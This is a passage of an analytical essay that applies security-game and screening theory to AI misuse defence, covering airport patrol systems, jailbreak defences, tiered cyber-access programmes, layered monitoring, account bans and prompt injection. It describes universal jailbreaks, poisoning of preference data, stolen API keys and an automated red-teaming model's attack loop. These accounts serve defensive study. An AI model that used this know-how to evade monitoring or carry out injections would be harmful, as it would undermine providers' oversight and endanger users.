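Air marshals don't meet this condition, because they fly round trips and can't easily protect only one of the flights. In principle, a marshal could travel as an ordinary passenger on the way back, but hijackers would have to believe that he would not intervene in a hijacking.

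In one of the paper's examples, a single patrol must cover either targets 1 and 2 together or two other places the attacker doesn't want. An attack on target 1 would do the defender little harm, but an attack on target 2 would be serious. If the patrol always covers both targets, the attacker prefers target 2. A defender who can commit therefore sends the patrol to the other two places half the time, which makes target 1 attractive enough to draw him away from target 2. If he can't see her coverage, this has no effect on him, and her only Nash strategy is to cover targets 1 and 2 all the time.

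Such cases seem to be rare. For each of many settings, the researchers generated 1,000 random games with ten targets. When the attacker could strike once, the two kinds of strategy generally differed in fewer than 6 percent of games, and they never differed once there were enough possible patrols.

The results change when an attacker can hit several targets. In another of the paper's examples, one guard protects three targets and the attacker hits two of them.

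| Target | Defender's loss, unguarded / guarded | Attacker's gain, unguarded / guarded |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11 / 10 | 3 / 1 |
| 2 | 3 / 0 | 2 / 0 |
| 3 | 3 / 0 | 2 / 0 |

Guarding target 1 hardly reduces the damage from an attack there, but it makes that attack much less attractive. A defender who can commit to a strategy guards target 1 two-thirds of the time and each of the other two targets one-sixth of the time. All three targets are then equally good for the attacker, who breaks the tie by striking target 2 or 3, and the defender loses 5.

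If the attacker can't see the defender's coverage, guarding target 1 can't deter him. Guarding it saves her at most 1, while guarding whichever of the other two targets he attacks more often saves her at least 1.5. In the only Nash equilibrium, she never guards target 1, he always attacks it, and she loses 12.5.

With a single attack, the defender's Stackelberg and Nash strategies would have been the same. The attacker would strike target 1 with probability 0.6 and each of the others with probability 0.2, which makes a guard equally valuable at every target. To keep those proportions with two attacks, the attacker would have to strike target 1 with probability 1.2, which is impossible.

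Misuse often resembles the case with several attacks. Someone who has found a jailbreak can use it for many requests, and the suspected ShinyHunters affiliates searched 1.8 million apps. A provider therefore can't assume that one strategy will suit both attackers who have studied its safeguards and those who haven't. In *Solving Stackelberg Games with Uncertain Observability*, Korzhyk, Conitzer and Parr include in their model whether the attacker can observe the defender's strategy, so the defender can plan for both possibilities.

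### Thieves, arsonists and wrong guesses

In a Bayesian Stackelberg game, the company can plan for both a thief and an arsonist. It commits to the coverage that does best on average across both types of attacker, and each type then picks its own best target.

Suppose a share q of attackers are arsonists and the rest are thieves. With the guard's time split 0.25/0.75, the company expects to lose 1 + 6.5q. With the worst-case split of 0.71/0.29, it expects to lose 2.86 whatever q is. The first plan is better if fewer than about 29 percent of attackers are arsonists. If 10 percent are, the expected loss under that plan is 1.65. No split in between beats both plans, because the expected loss changes linearly from one to the other.

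The zero-sum plan can be exactly right even when most attackers aren't trying to hurt the defender, as long as a substantial minority are.

Stackelberg security games are hard to solve when there are many targets. A defender can assign ten guards to 100 targets in more than 17 trillion ways. Paruchuri, Pearce and colleagues developed an efficient exact algorithm for Bayesian Stackelberg games in *Playing Games for Security* (2008). *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games* points out that such methods, which list every possible deployment, still work only for small security games.

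A longer list of types doesn't help if the payoffs are wrong. Suppose the guard spends 0.25 of his time at the laboratory and 0.75 at the shop, but the thief values the laboratory at 2.5, not the 2 the company assumed. The thief expects 1.875 at the laboratory and 1.5 at the shop, so he goes to the laboratory, and the company's loss rises from 1.0 to 7.5.

The company can add a margin of safety by having the guard spend 35 percent of the time at the laboratory. The thief then still prefers the shop unless he values the laboratory at more than about 3.2. The expected loss rises from 1.0 to 1.4, which is still half the loss under the worst-case plan.

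### Attackers who make mistakes

Even if the company knows the thief's payoffs, he may not calculate as carefully as the theory assumes. In quantal response, a common model of this, people are more likely to choose better options but don't always choose the best one. The Coast Guard's patrol system, PROTECT, models attackers this way.

In one version, the attacker picks each target with a probability proportional to e raised to his expected payoff. When the guard's time is split 0.25/0.75, the thief expects 1.5 from either target, so he picks each half the time. The company then loses 4.25 on average, more than under the worst-case plan. Splitting the guard's time evenly reduces the loss to about 2.36, because the shop is then clearly better for the thief and he rarely picks the laboratory by mistake.

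The most precise plan can therefore be the most fragile, because it leaves the attacker indifferent between two targets. A small mistake by either side then leads him to attack the wrong one for the defender.

*A Framework for Evaluating Deployed Security Systems* (Taylor, Kiekintveld and colleagues, 2010) describes experiments that tested such plans on people. Volunteers tried to steal gold from pirates, who guarded it as the police might guard airport terminals, and earned money according to their results. Some could see exactly how often the pirates guarded each place, and others had little or no information. In every condition, coverage calculated from a Stackelberg game did better than guarding each place equally often, frequently by a large margin.

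Plans designed around human weaknesses did even better against some of the volunteers. One of these plans accounted for anchoring bias, which here means the tendency to assume that every place is about equally well guarded unless there is clear evidence otherwise. But the volunteers weren't criminals, and a spy with months to prepare may make fewer mistakes.

### Airports, flights and harbours

Security forces in the US have used these games since August 2007, when the police at Los Angeles International Airport began using a program called ARMOR. It schedules vehicle checkpoints on the roads into the airport and patrols of the eight terminals by bomb-sniffing dogs. The program solves a Bayesian Stackelberg game with several types of attacker, then draws each day's schedule at random from the solution. Related programs are IRIS, which assigns federal air marshals to flights, and PROTECT,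 which plans Coast Guard patrols in ports.

Before ARMOR, the airport police ran one checkpoint at a time, left it in place all day and moved it between roads in a fixed, repeating order. Anyone who wrote down the order could predict the next location. A random schedule removes that weakness, even if it isn't computed with game theory.

To show that the game theory helped too, Taylor and colleagues compared ARMOR with schedules that treat every target alike. Three dog teams on ARMOR's schedule did better than six on a uniformly random one. But this result comes from the game model, in which security experts estimated the payoffs and attackers behave as the model assumes.

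They also checked whether errors in the payoffs would matter. When they quadrupled the police's losses from successful attacks, the best schedule stayed the same with one or three checkpoints and changed only slightly with two. This is less reassuring than it seems, because when there is one type of attacker and each guard covers one target, the best coverage normally depends only on the attacker's payoffs. In the example with the laboratory and the shop, quadrupling the company's losses would not change the best coverage, but a small error about the thief's preferences would lead to large losses. Taylor and colleagues warn that arbitrary changes in the payoffs can change the best schedule arbitrarily.

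Evidence from outside the model is more limited. In January 2009, police found firearms in seven stops at ARMOR's checkpoints and made five arrests. Taylor and colleagues call this encouraging but not conclusive. They had no comparable figures from before ARMOR, and the airport had also received money for more checkpoints. People who carry guns to an airport are not necessarily planning an attack. The police could override the program's schedules and chose not to, which suggests they trusted it.

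Such patrols are mainly meant to deter attacks, and nobody can count the attacks that people decided not to make. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported in *Aviation Security* (2017) that the air marshals cost about $800 million in 2015 and that officials described deterrence as one of their main contributions, but that the government had no information on whether they deterred anyone. The Department of Homeland Security's inspector general titled a summary from the same year *FAMS' Contribution to Aviation Transportation Security is Questionable* (FAMS is the Federal Air Marshal Service).

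These criticisms apply to the whole service rather than to IRIS, and the service didn't base all its decisions on a formal model. GAO's *Federal Air Marshal Service* (2016) found that the service divided its staff between domestic and international flights without considering risk, and that its domestic strategy relied on experts' judgement instead of a risk assessment. Still, better scheduling can't achieve much if marshals deter few attacks.

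Economists have nevertheless estimated large benefits. von Winterfeldt, Rose and colleagues (2022), in *Centers of Excellence Landscape III*, report these figures in 2017 dollars.

| System | User | Cost | Estimated net benefit (median) |
|---|---|---|---|
| IRIS | Federal Air Marshal Service | $1.75 million | $530 million |
| PROTECT | Coast Guard | $0.71 million | $35.5 million |
| ARMOR | Los Angeles airport police | $1.06 million | $29.0 million |

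In *Retrospective Benefit–Cost Analysis of Security-Enhancing and Cost-Saving Technologies* (2020), Farrow and von Winterfeldt estimated that the airport and air marshal systems cost so little that they would be worthwhile even if their benefits were a tenth as large. The estimates depend on an assumption of rationality, not on counts of attacks before and after the systems were introduced, and the paper reports large uncertainties about how much the systems reduced risk. Von Winterfeldt and colleagues work at the research centre that helped to fund ARMOR, and they found that benefits exceeded costs in all 25 projects they selected.

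There is good evidence that these programs produce less predictable schedules than people do, at low cost, but it is unknown whether they have prevented any attacks. After GAO's criticism, the Transportation Security Administration, which runs the air marshals, spent 2018 to 2021 studying "threat shifting", or how attackers change their plans in response to security measures. Threat shifting matters for counting benefits because Taylor and colleagues treat an attacker who leaves Los Angeles airport for another target as a success for ARMOR, just as an AI company might count a criminal's move to an open-weight model as a success.

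### Proposals for AI oversight

Kim, Choo and colleagues (2026) propose security games for three problems in AI in *Incentive-Aware AI Safety via Strategic Resource Allocation*, but do not test them experimentally. In support, they write that such games have saved the US government over $100 million. They cite Farrow and von Winterfeldt's study and *Assessing the Benefits and Costs of Homeland Security Research* (2019), which tried out the same kind of benefit-cost analysis on ten Coast Guard projects. The figure is therefore an estimate with the weaknesses just described.

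Their first proposal concerns training data. Developers often pay people to compare a model's replies, then train the model to produce the kind they prefer. A dishonest worker could submit false comparisons to make the model misbehave, and Kim and colleagues cite research in which corrupting 1 to 5 percent of the comparisons was enough to change a model's output. In their game, the targets are pieces of data, the guards are auditors, and the developer commits to a random pattern of checks.

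Security games fit dataset auditing fairly naturally. A dataset is a finite list, auditors' time is scarce, and checking an honest worker's answer does the worker little harm. Workers can't see the whole auditing plan, but they may notice whose answers the auditors tend to recheck. Kim and colleagues therefore consider it cautious to assume that the attacker sees the plan. However, someone who corrupts 1 percent of a dataset of 100,000 comparisons attacks 1,000 targets at once. With so many attacks, a plan designed for an attacker who sees it may no longer work well against one who doesn't.

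The second proposal is to divide reviewers among subjects, such as medicine, law and programming, when testing a model before release. Programming errors may be more common, but medical errors do more harm. The adversary is either a person who looks for poorly tested subjects or a way to represent uncertainty about where the model will fail.

These two adversaries call for different plans. Suppose a medical error does 10 units of harm and a programming error does 4. If an attacker tries to do the most harm by looking for whatever the reviewers neglected, the reviewers should divide their time as the guard did at the laboratory and spend 71 percent of it on medicine.

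The rate of ordinary errors doesn't depend on which subject the reviewers check. If the model makes an error in one medical answer in 100 and one programming answer in 20, the expected harm per answer is 0.1 in medicine and 0.2 in programming. Suppose the model gives equal numbers of answers in each subject, and full-time review of a subject would remove all its errors and part-time review a proportional share. The reviewers should spend all their time on programming, which leaves 0.1 units of harm. The worst-case plan would leave 0.17. For ordinary errors, planning for the worst case makes sense only if the developer has little idea how often each kind occurs.

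The third proposal is to decide which model should handle which task. A company may have an expensive, reliable model and a cheap one that fails more often. The reliable model acts as the guard, and an attack is a malicious prompt or a failure on a task the company gave to the cheap model. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that such tasks don't form a neat list, that the company may not know how risky each model is, and that the payoffs may shift quickly.

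### A Stackelberg game that is still zero-sum

A game in which the defender moves first can still have exactly opposed payoffs. *Toward a Dynamic Stackelberg Game-Theoretic Framework for Agentic AI Defense* (Han and Zhu, 2025) models a conversation in which the defender leads by giving a reply and the attacker responds with the next prompt. A successful jailbreak gives the attacker a payoff of 1 and the defender a payoff of −1. Every other outcome gives both 0.

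Leading also means something different in the two games. In a security game, the attacker knows how likely the guards are to be in each place but not where they will be today, and this uncertainty protects the defender. In Han and Zhu's game, the attacker sees the actual reply before choosing his next prompt.

Their defence, the Purple Agent, searches for attacks before real attackers find them. It works in four steps:

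1. When a prompt succeeds as a jailbreak, the agent stores it.
2. When a prompt gets a safe reply, the agent generates follow-up prompts that an attacker might try next.
3. It tests these on the model and stores any that work.
4. It blocks every later prompt whose meaning is very close to a stored one.

The researchers tested it with an automated attacker that concentrates on the most promising lines of conversation. The table gives the average number of successful jailbreaks over five runs of up to 100 prompts each.

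| Model | No Purple Agent | With Purple Agent |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 46.4 | 17.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 36.0 | 23.4 |
| Qwen-Plus | 31.0 | 18.0 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 33.8 | 27.2 |

The defence helps, but many attacks still succeed. With 200 prompts, attacks on DeepSeek-V3 succeeded 39.4 times on average, down from 79.0. The small drop for Llama could be due to chance.

Refusing carries no penalty in this game, so a defender that blocked everything would score 0, the best possible score. Han and Zhu argue that their agent is precise because it blocked few prompts as a result of its simulations, about ten in each run of 200. But those prompts all came from the attacker's search, so we can't tell from this how often the agent would block ordinary users. They did not test it on a separate set of harmless requests. Suppose the poisoner from the earlier example got an answer about deadly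 combinations of medicines. If the agent recognised this as a jailbreak, it would store the question and then block the nurse who asked the same thing.

### The six assumptions side by side

Security games relax some assumptions of zero-sum self-play and keep others. The table compares self-play of the kind used in Self-RedTeam with security games like those used at airports.

| Assumption | Zero-sum self-play | Stackelberg security games |
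|---|---|---|
| One attacker | One attacker that learns during training | One attacker, or several types with known probabilities in the Bayesian version |
| Exactly opposed payoffs | Yes, the attacker gets the negative of the defender's score | No, each player has separate payoffs for every target |
| Free attacks | Yes | Usually the attacker must strike, but payoffs can include costs and a modeller can let him stay at home |
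| Requests show whether they are harmful | Yes, a judge labels each text | Yes in effect, since only attackers are players |
| Both sides adapt until neither gains by changing | Training may approach this point | The defender calculates her plan and the attacker makes his best reply, or an imperfect one under quantal response |
| A single exchange | One prompt and one reply | Usually one attack after a period of watching |

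Security games improve on self-play most in how they represent payoffs. A provider could use one to model both the fraudster and the saboteur from the earlier example and work out how each would respond to a safeguard, but it would have trouble specifying the game's inputs.

Nobody can list all the harmful requests that people might send to a language model in the way that one can list the eight terminals at Los Angeles airport. A provider could group the requests by subject, such as fraud and biology, but one jailbreak might work for many subjects at once. Security games normally assume that the result of an attack depends only on the target and whether it is guarded. Checking is also less scarce in one respect, since an automatic filter can check every request while a dog team can't be in every terminal. Security games are therefore better suited to dividing up the time of investigators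 and testers than to deciding how a model should answer.

An AI company would have to guess the payoffs. Airport police can ask experts how attractive each terminal is to a terrorist, but the company would have to estimate what spies, scammers and bored teenagers each want from every subject, and its reports on banned accounts contain little about how much harm those accounts did. When the thief valued the laboratory slightly more, the loss rose from 1.0 to 7.5, and a company's guesses about a foreign intelligence service could be off by much more.

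The standard security game leaves out harmless users, even though real checkpoints stop mostly harmless people. Taylor and colleagues note that none of the evaluations of ARMOR had measured its downsides, such as longer waits for travellers. Leaving out harmless people may not matter much at an airport, because the police can search a car, find no weapon and let the driver go after a few minutes. But a provider can't search a dual-use request in the same way, and a user who is refused may lose the whole benefit of the answer.

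Adding these users can change which plan is best. Suppose a full-time guard at the jewellery shop would put off honest customers worth 5 to the company, and a part-time guard would put off a proportional share. With the guard there three-quarters of the time, the company loses 1.0 to the thief and 3.75 in lost business, a total of 4.75. If the guard never goes to the shop, the thief robs it every time, but the company loses only 4.

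## Access rules, monitoring and bans

An AI provider can check who is sending a request, watch what the account does over the following months, and close the account if it looks dangerous. Zero-sum self-play leaves all of this out, because the game ends after one prompt and one reply.

Checking users as well as their messages could distinguish a nurse from a poisoner who types the same question. Asking users who they are won't work, because the poisoner will also claim to be a nurse. The provider needs a test that is easier for a real nurse to pass, and in the 1970s economists worked out the conditions under which such tests succeed.

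### Signalling and screening

*Job Market Signaling* (Spence, 1973) models employers who can't tell which applicants are productive. Suppose a productive worker is worth 2 to an employer and an unproductive one 1. Education y costs an unproductive worker y but a productive worker only y/2, because she finds studying easier. Employers pay 2 to anyone whose education reaches a required level and 1 to everyone else.

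Meeting the requirement therefore raises a worker's pay by 1. The unproductive worker won't meet it if the required level is above 1, and the productive worker will if it is below 2. Any level between 1 and 2 therefore sorts the two correctly, even if the education teaches them nothing useful.

Spence's workers choose a signal to send, whereas in screening the side that lacks the information offers terms that lead people to reveal which kind they are. *Equilibrium in Competitive Insurance Markets* (Michael Rothschild and Joseph Stiglitz, 1976) describes insurers who offer full cover at a high price and partial cover at a low one. People who expect to have accidents choose full cover, and people at low risk settle for partial cover. This leaves the low-risk people worse off, because they would like full cover at a price that matches their risk. An insurer that offered it would attract high-risk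 people too.

An AI provider can offer a restricted model to everyone and a less restricted one to people who pass a check. This sorts users correctly only if the extra access is worth the burden of the check for a legitimate user but not for an attacker.

Suppose the extra access is worth $1,200 a year to a criminal and the same amount to a security researcher, who looks for flaws so that companies can fix them. The researcher already has a passport, an employer and a professional certificate, so to pass the check she only has to spend some time and buy a hardware security key. The criminal has to buy a stolen identity and make up a work history.

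| Applicant | Value of access | Cost of passing the check | Gain from applying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher at a security firm | $1,200 | $200 | $1,000 |
| Researcher with no employer | $1,200 | $1,300 | −$100 |
| Criminal | $1,200 | $2,000 | −$800 |

The check keeps the criminal away without the provider having to identify him, but it also keeps the independent researcher away. It stops working if the model improves so much that access is worth more than $2,000 to the criminal, which is a reason to demand more proof for more dangerous abilities.

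Raising the price would not help here, because everybody would pay $500 a year and nobody would pay $1,300. If the criminal expected to earn more from access than the researchers did, a rising price would drive the researchers away first.

### From Project Glasswing to Fable and Mythos

In April 2026, Anthropic began by giving its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, to organisations it had selected for Project Glasswing, an effort to find and repair flaws in important software. Anthropic lists Apple, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation among the launch partners. According to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), the first 50 or so partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws, and in June the company added about 150 organisations.

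A criminal would find it very hard to impersonate Apple. But a list of about 200 organisations leaves out most of the people who defend computer networks, so Anthropic also began taking applications.

The current arrangement resembles the insurers' menu. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that the two are the same underlying model. Anyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards on cybersecurity and biology. Organisations that do beneficial work in those fields can apply for Mythos. Both cost the same per word, so access to Mythos depends on proof of that work rather than on price.

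The safeguards seem to have little effect on ordinary users outside the restricted subjects. Mythos scored 75.3 percent and Fable 74.6 on a test of scientific research tasks, and Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* attributes the gap to tasks where Fable's safeguards intervened. Within the restricted subjects, the safeguards can be a nuisance. Silicon Canals complained that the first version, Fable 5, handed the question of what a prion is (a misfolded protein that causes disease) to a weaker model. Anthropic responded by loosening the filters and letting approved biologists apply for Mythos.

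In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, the blogger thezvi defends the cautious version. He argues that Anthropic would never have released the model to everyone without the safeguards, so a user who gets the weaker model for 5 percent of requests should compare that with getting it for every request. This is a good argument for the general public, but a weaker one for a biologist whose questions trigger the safeguards every day.

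### More access for more proof

Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* has offered three tiers of access for security work since October 2026.

| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work allowed | Analysing malware, responding to attacks, confirming flaws | Authorised attacks on systems to test them, writing exploits | Authorised tests of critical systems, such as power grids |
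| Who can apply | Organisations and individuals | Organisations | Organisations |
| Main evidence | Identity or business check, description of the work | Also background checks and proof of professional testing | Also an in-depth review with the US government |
| Users | No default limit | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks | None |

Some of the evidence follows Spence's principle closely. A small testing firm without a recognised accreditation must show, among other things, that it registered as a business at least a year ago. An established firm already meets this requirement, while a criminal who sets up a fake company has to wait a year. A larger firm can qualify with a recent public credit for discovering a software flaw, but this separates applicants less well because a skilled criminal might also be able to earn one.

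OpenAI's programme, Trusted Access for Cyber, developed similarly. It started in February 2026 with automated identity checks and then added tiers for people willing to go through further verification, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models*. In August, OpenAI introduced two tiers under the name Daybreak. Blue is for most defenders, and Red is for advanced work such as developing exploits.

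OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) shows how much the access tier matters for the most sensitive work. The company tested how often its models would carry out requests such as building a chain of exploits or bypassing a login.

| Model and access | Advanced requests completed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, standard access | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Daybreak Blue | 2.0% |
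| GPT-5.5-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 95.0% |

Blue removes the filters around the model but not the model's training to refuse, so it makes almost no difference to these requests. It is meant for more routine defensive work, which OpenAI admits its filters also block. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that many defenders faced high refusal rates across the leading models. The standard model's 98.5 percent refusal rate is not a false-alarm rate, however, because a provider would want to refuse many of the same requests from a stranger.

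### Layers of monitoring

A criminal who can't get trusted access can still try his luck with an ordinary account. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6 describes several layers of defence against him:

1. Training teaches the model to refuse harmful requests.
2. In the two larger versions of the model, classifiers watch its internal activity as it writes. If they detect signs of a harmful answer, the system pauses the answer until a separate check has decided whether to block it.
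3. A fast filter picks out conversations about hacking, biology or chemistry and passes them to a slower model, which reasons about the reply and can block it.
4. Other systems look for patterns across conversations. They refer suspicious accounts for closer automated review and sometimes to a person.

OpenAI reasons that severe harm takes a chain of successful steps, so the safeguards can still prevent it after an attacker has completed one of them. On a deliberately difficult set of examples, the monitoring system caught 94.8 percent of the high-risk biology cases and 80.6 percent of the cybersecurity ones.

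Suppose an attack requires five harmful answers, and the safeguards block each attempt independently with probability 0.806. An attacker who has one try at each step gets all five answers only about once in 3,600 attacks. But if he can keep trying, he gets them after about 26 requests on average. Requiring several steps therefore offers little protection unless failed attempts have consequences for him.

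Assuming that the five steps are independent is also optimistic, because a single universal jailbreak, which works on many different requests, could get an attacker through all of them. The UK government's AI Security Institute found universal jailbreaks for hacking in every round of its tests of GPT-5.6, often within hours. Its testers had help that real attackers lack, including access to the monitor's reasoning. OpenAI worked to block the jailbreaks they reported, but the institute expects further testing to find similar ones.

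Some of OpenAI's own figures are more encouraging. The company used over 700,000 GPU hours to search automatically for universal jailbreaks. With the best one, the model solved 10 percent of a set of hacking tasks despite the safeguards, and none after OpenAI strengthened them.

The stricter safeguards also affect harmless users. OpenAI estimates that GPT-5.6 Sol's safeguards block about ten times as much potentially harmful cyber activity as earlier ones did. Users can send a blocked request to a weaker model. In biology, the model itself became less restrictive. It refused 1.1 percent of harmless advanced questions in OpenAI's test, down from 8.3 percent for GPT-5.5, but unsafe replies to the most dangerous requests rose from 4.2 to 5.7 percent.

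### What losing an account costs

An attacker who fails against a real provider can lose their account. OpenAI may respond to suspicious behaviour by restricting an account, telling the user to apply for trusted access, or suspending or banning them. Business customers whose software serves many people can attach an identifier to each person's requests, so that OpenAI can act against one person without cutting off the rest.

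A ban costs a user only the price of another account. Suppose the provider closes an account at its third blocked request, and the criminal from the previous example still needs five harmful answers. He can keep the answers he already has when he moves to a new account, and he will use between seven and eight accounts on average. The table shows what he can expect to spend on them.

| | New account costs $10 | New account requires a $2,000 false identity |
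|---|---|---|
| No bans | $10 | $2,000 |
| Ban at the third blocked request | about $76 | about $15,200 |

If the five answers are worth $10,000 to him, neither identity checks nor bans alone would deter him, but the two together would. A universal jailbreak that never triggers the safeguards would remove this deterrent, because he would then need only one account.

The same rule would also ban some honest users. A researcher who sent 20 requests a day, with one in 100 wrongly blocked, would lose her account after about 15 days. OpenAI calls account-level enforcement "a coarse tool" for this reason, and says it expanded trusted access to give verified defenders a better route. A provider can ban unverified users more strictly if the honest users who most resemble attackers can get verified access instead.

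Published figures don't show how well these measures work. Guru and colleagues analysed only a sample of the accounts that Anthropic banned for cyber misuse. On the main pages of their programmes, neither Anthropic nor OpenAI says how many applicants it has turned down. Even that number would be hard to interpret, because a low rejection rate could mean either that screening is lax or that it deters criminals from applying, as the theory predicts it will when it works.

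### False and borrowed identities

The theory holds only if a false identity costs an attacker more than access is worth, but stolen documents may be cheap. Anthropic asks individuals for a physical identity document and may ask for a live selfie. It prefers evidence it can check in a public register, and warns that a LinkedIn profile or a screenshot usually isn't enough. Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* describes a similar government ID check at OpenAI.

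Rejected applicants to Anthropic's programme can try again after seven days. This helps an honest person who forgot a document, but it could also help a patient criminal. If each false application had an independent 5 percent chance of success, someone who applied every week would have a 93 percent chance of getting in within a year. Anthropic would presumably notice the same person applying 52 times, so the criminal would need new identities, which again raises his costs.

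He might do better to borrow an honest person's access. The researcher in the earlier example spent $200 on the check, and the criminal would pay up to $1,200 to avoid it, so they could both profit from a deal. But OpenAI forbids users from sharing or reselling access, and the researcher would risk losing her own access, and perhaps her career, if the criminal's requests gave her away.

People can also get around the check by stealing access, as the hacktivist did with the stolen API keys. OpenAI now requires individual members to use a physical security key, which a thief can't copy from a distance. Anthropic requires organisations to replace their API keys at least every seven days, and from 15 December 2026 it will no longer allow long-lived keys even in the lowest tier. If the hacktivist's keys had expired every week, he would have had to keep stealing new ones.

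### Researchers without an institution

Screening is unfair to honest people who cannot easily prove their honesty. Independent researchers find many software flaws, but neither OpenAI nor Anthropic lets individuals apply for the tier that covers writing exploits. OpenAI's lower tier does not reduce refusals on its newest models, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, whereas every tier of Anthropic's programme includes Mythos 5.2. OpenAI's programme is also unavailable in some regions.

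Mistakes are hard to appeal. OpenAI removed some individual members' access because of a technical error in its verification process. It apologised and invited them to apply again, but didn't guarantee they would regain access. Its support staff can't overturn a failed verification or explain the checks behind it.

The companies also gain power over the cybersecurity market. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) points out that the companies now help decide which defenders can use the most advanced tools. A small security firm that waits months for approval may lose customers to a rival that was approved immediately, even if both are equally honest.

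Anthropic's programme addresses some of these complaints. It has a separate route for small testing firms, and applicants who don't qualify for a higher tier may still qualify for a lower one. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* describes $35 million in credits for open-source security and a product in which business customers can use Mythos 5 to scan their code and suggest repairs. A tool limited to that job is less useful to an attacker than the model itself, so the provider can ask for less proof. None of this helps a skilled independent researcher who needs to write an exploit to show that a flaw is real.

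### Privacy

Anthropic keeps data from its Mythos models for 30 days by default, because a provider can't spot a pattern across a month of conversations if it deletes each one immediately. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention* warned business customers that safety monitoring is now close to "potential government visibility". The defenders whom the programmes are meant to help may have the most to lose, since their conversations can describe unrepaired flaws.

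Anthropic's answer is a system called Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which keeps the records on computers the customer controls and runs automated monitoring there. It is not yet generally available. In the meantime, Anthropic lets eligible customers who were already exempt from data retention stay exempt for Mythos 5.2. The new system would protect companies' records better than individual applicants' privacy, because individuals still have to submit an identity document.

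### Attackers inside approved organisations

An employee of an approved company doesn't need a false identity. His employer has already gone through the check, so he loses nothing by misusing the access until someone notices. The screening condition then fails no matter how strict the check was, and the provider has to rely on limiting and monitoring what he does.

Anthropic's two access tiers, capped at 75 and 25 users, limit the number of people who could prove dishonest. If one employee in 1,000 would misuse the access, a group of 75 has about a 7 percent chance of including at least one such person, and a group of 25 about 2.5 percent. In both tiers, every user must belong to the team named in the application, and organisations must confirm that they run background checks and control the devices their staff use. OpenAI leaves its reduced safeguards off until an administrator enables them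 for particular users or projects.

Monitoring is harder here because the employee's job may involve writing exploits. An exploit for a client's server can look the same as one for a stranger's, and the conversation may not show whether the owner agreed to the test. The threat of a ban also does little to deter someone who needs access only once. A spy could do two years of honest work, then use the model for a single valuable attack and never log in again.

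## Where the zero-sum model fits

A spy who works honestly for two years to prepare a single attack comes close to the attacker in a zero-sum game. The effort hardly matters to him, and the provider can't offer him anything that would make him stop. The best argument for the zero-sum model is that a provider usually doesn't know how many such people it faces or what they want, and a plan for the worst possible attacker doesn't depend on knowing anyone's motives.

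### Minimax as insurance

A defender's minimax strategy caps her expected loss, even if she is wrong about whether the attacker wants money or revenge, and even if he misjudges his own interests. The company with a laboratory and a jewellery shop, for example, could protect itself against an arsonist by accepting a somewhat larger loss to a thief.

To get this insurance, the defender has to limit her own loss rather than the attacker's gain. *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games* gives an example with one guard and three targets. The attacker finds the targets equally attractive, but the defender values a catch more at some than at others. Suppose a catch is worth 1 at the first target, 2 at the second and 3 at the third, and a miss is worth 0.

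If the defender divides the guard's time equally, the attacker succeeds two-thirds of the time wherever he goes, and any other split gives him a better chance at some target. But she can count on an average payoff of only 1/3, because he may choose the first target. If she splits the time 6/11, 3/11 and 2/11 instead, her average payoff is 6/11 wherever he goes, even though he escapes nine times out of eleven at the third target. A provider that only minimises its attack success rate is like the defender who divides the time equally, because it limits how often attackers succeed but not how much harm their successes do.

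The damage limit L holds whatever the attacker's motive, but only for attack methods included in the game. If the attacker in the game can only write prompts, L doesn't limit the damage from a stolen API key.

L must also include everything the defender stands to lose, including the harm that over-refusal does to ordinary users, which people often leave out. Suppose a provider is choosing between two models with these expected losses per 1,000 conversations.

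| | Largest expected harm from attacks | Harm from needless refusals | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious model | 10 | 60 | 70 |
| Permissive model | 40 | 5 | 45 |

A provider that counts only attacks will choose the cautious model and believe that it can lose at most 10. But it may lose 70, when it would have lost at most 45 with the permissive model.

The game can still be zero-sum when we count the loss to ordinary users. The attacker's choices normally don't affect how many ordinary users the model refuses, so we can add the users' loss to his payoff without changing his behaviour. The two players' payoffs then sum to zero again, and the defender can minimise her largest total loss in the usual way. This stops working if attackers can cause refusals for other people, for instance by using a harmless phrase so often in attacks that the provider starts to block it.

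### Prompt injection as a game

Most of the problems with the zero-sum model don't arise in prompt injection. The user and the provider are on the same side, and a planted instruction rarely has a legitimate use, so ordinary users lose almost nothing when the model ignores it. The benefit B in the formula for the refusal threshold is therefore close to zero. The model should then ignore such instructions even if very few are malicious, and the provider doesn't need to know the base rate.

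An exception is when the user wants the assistant to follow instructions in the text it reads. A programmer may want it to follow the setup instructions in a project's files, and an office worker may ask it to do whatever the manager's email says. The assistant then has to work out which text has the user's authority, which is harder than ignoring all instructions in files and emails.

The attacker's gain and the victim's loss also differ in size. A thief might earn $50 from a stolen password that costs its owner $5,000. But the thief and the owner have little to bargain over. Although the fraudster accepted an honest sales letter, the assistant has no similar alternative that would satisfy both the thief and the owner.

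### How GPT-Red trains

The largest published use of self-play for safety mainly targets prompt injection. In *GPT-Red*, Eric Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI describe a model they trained to attack other models, so that the company could find weaknesses and train later models to resist such attacks. OpenAI doesn't release GPT-Red to the public.

The researchers took tasks that they already used to train ordinary abilities, such as searching the web, reading email and writing code, and gave the attacker a place to interfere. A round works like this:

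1. The system picks a task, a defender and a goal for the attacker, such as stealing simulated private data or deleting a folder.
2. GPT-Red drafts an attack, tries it on the defender and revises it. It can do this a limited number of times.
3. It submits a final version, and automatic checks reject any attack that breaks the rules.
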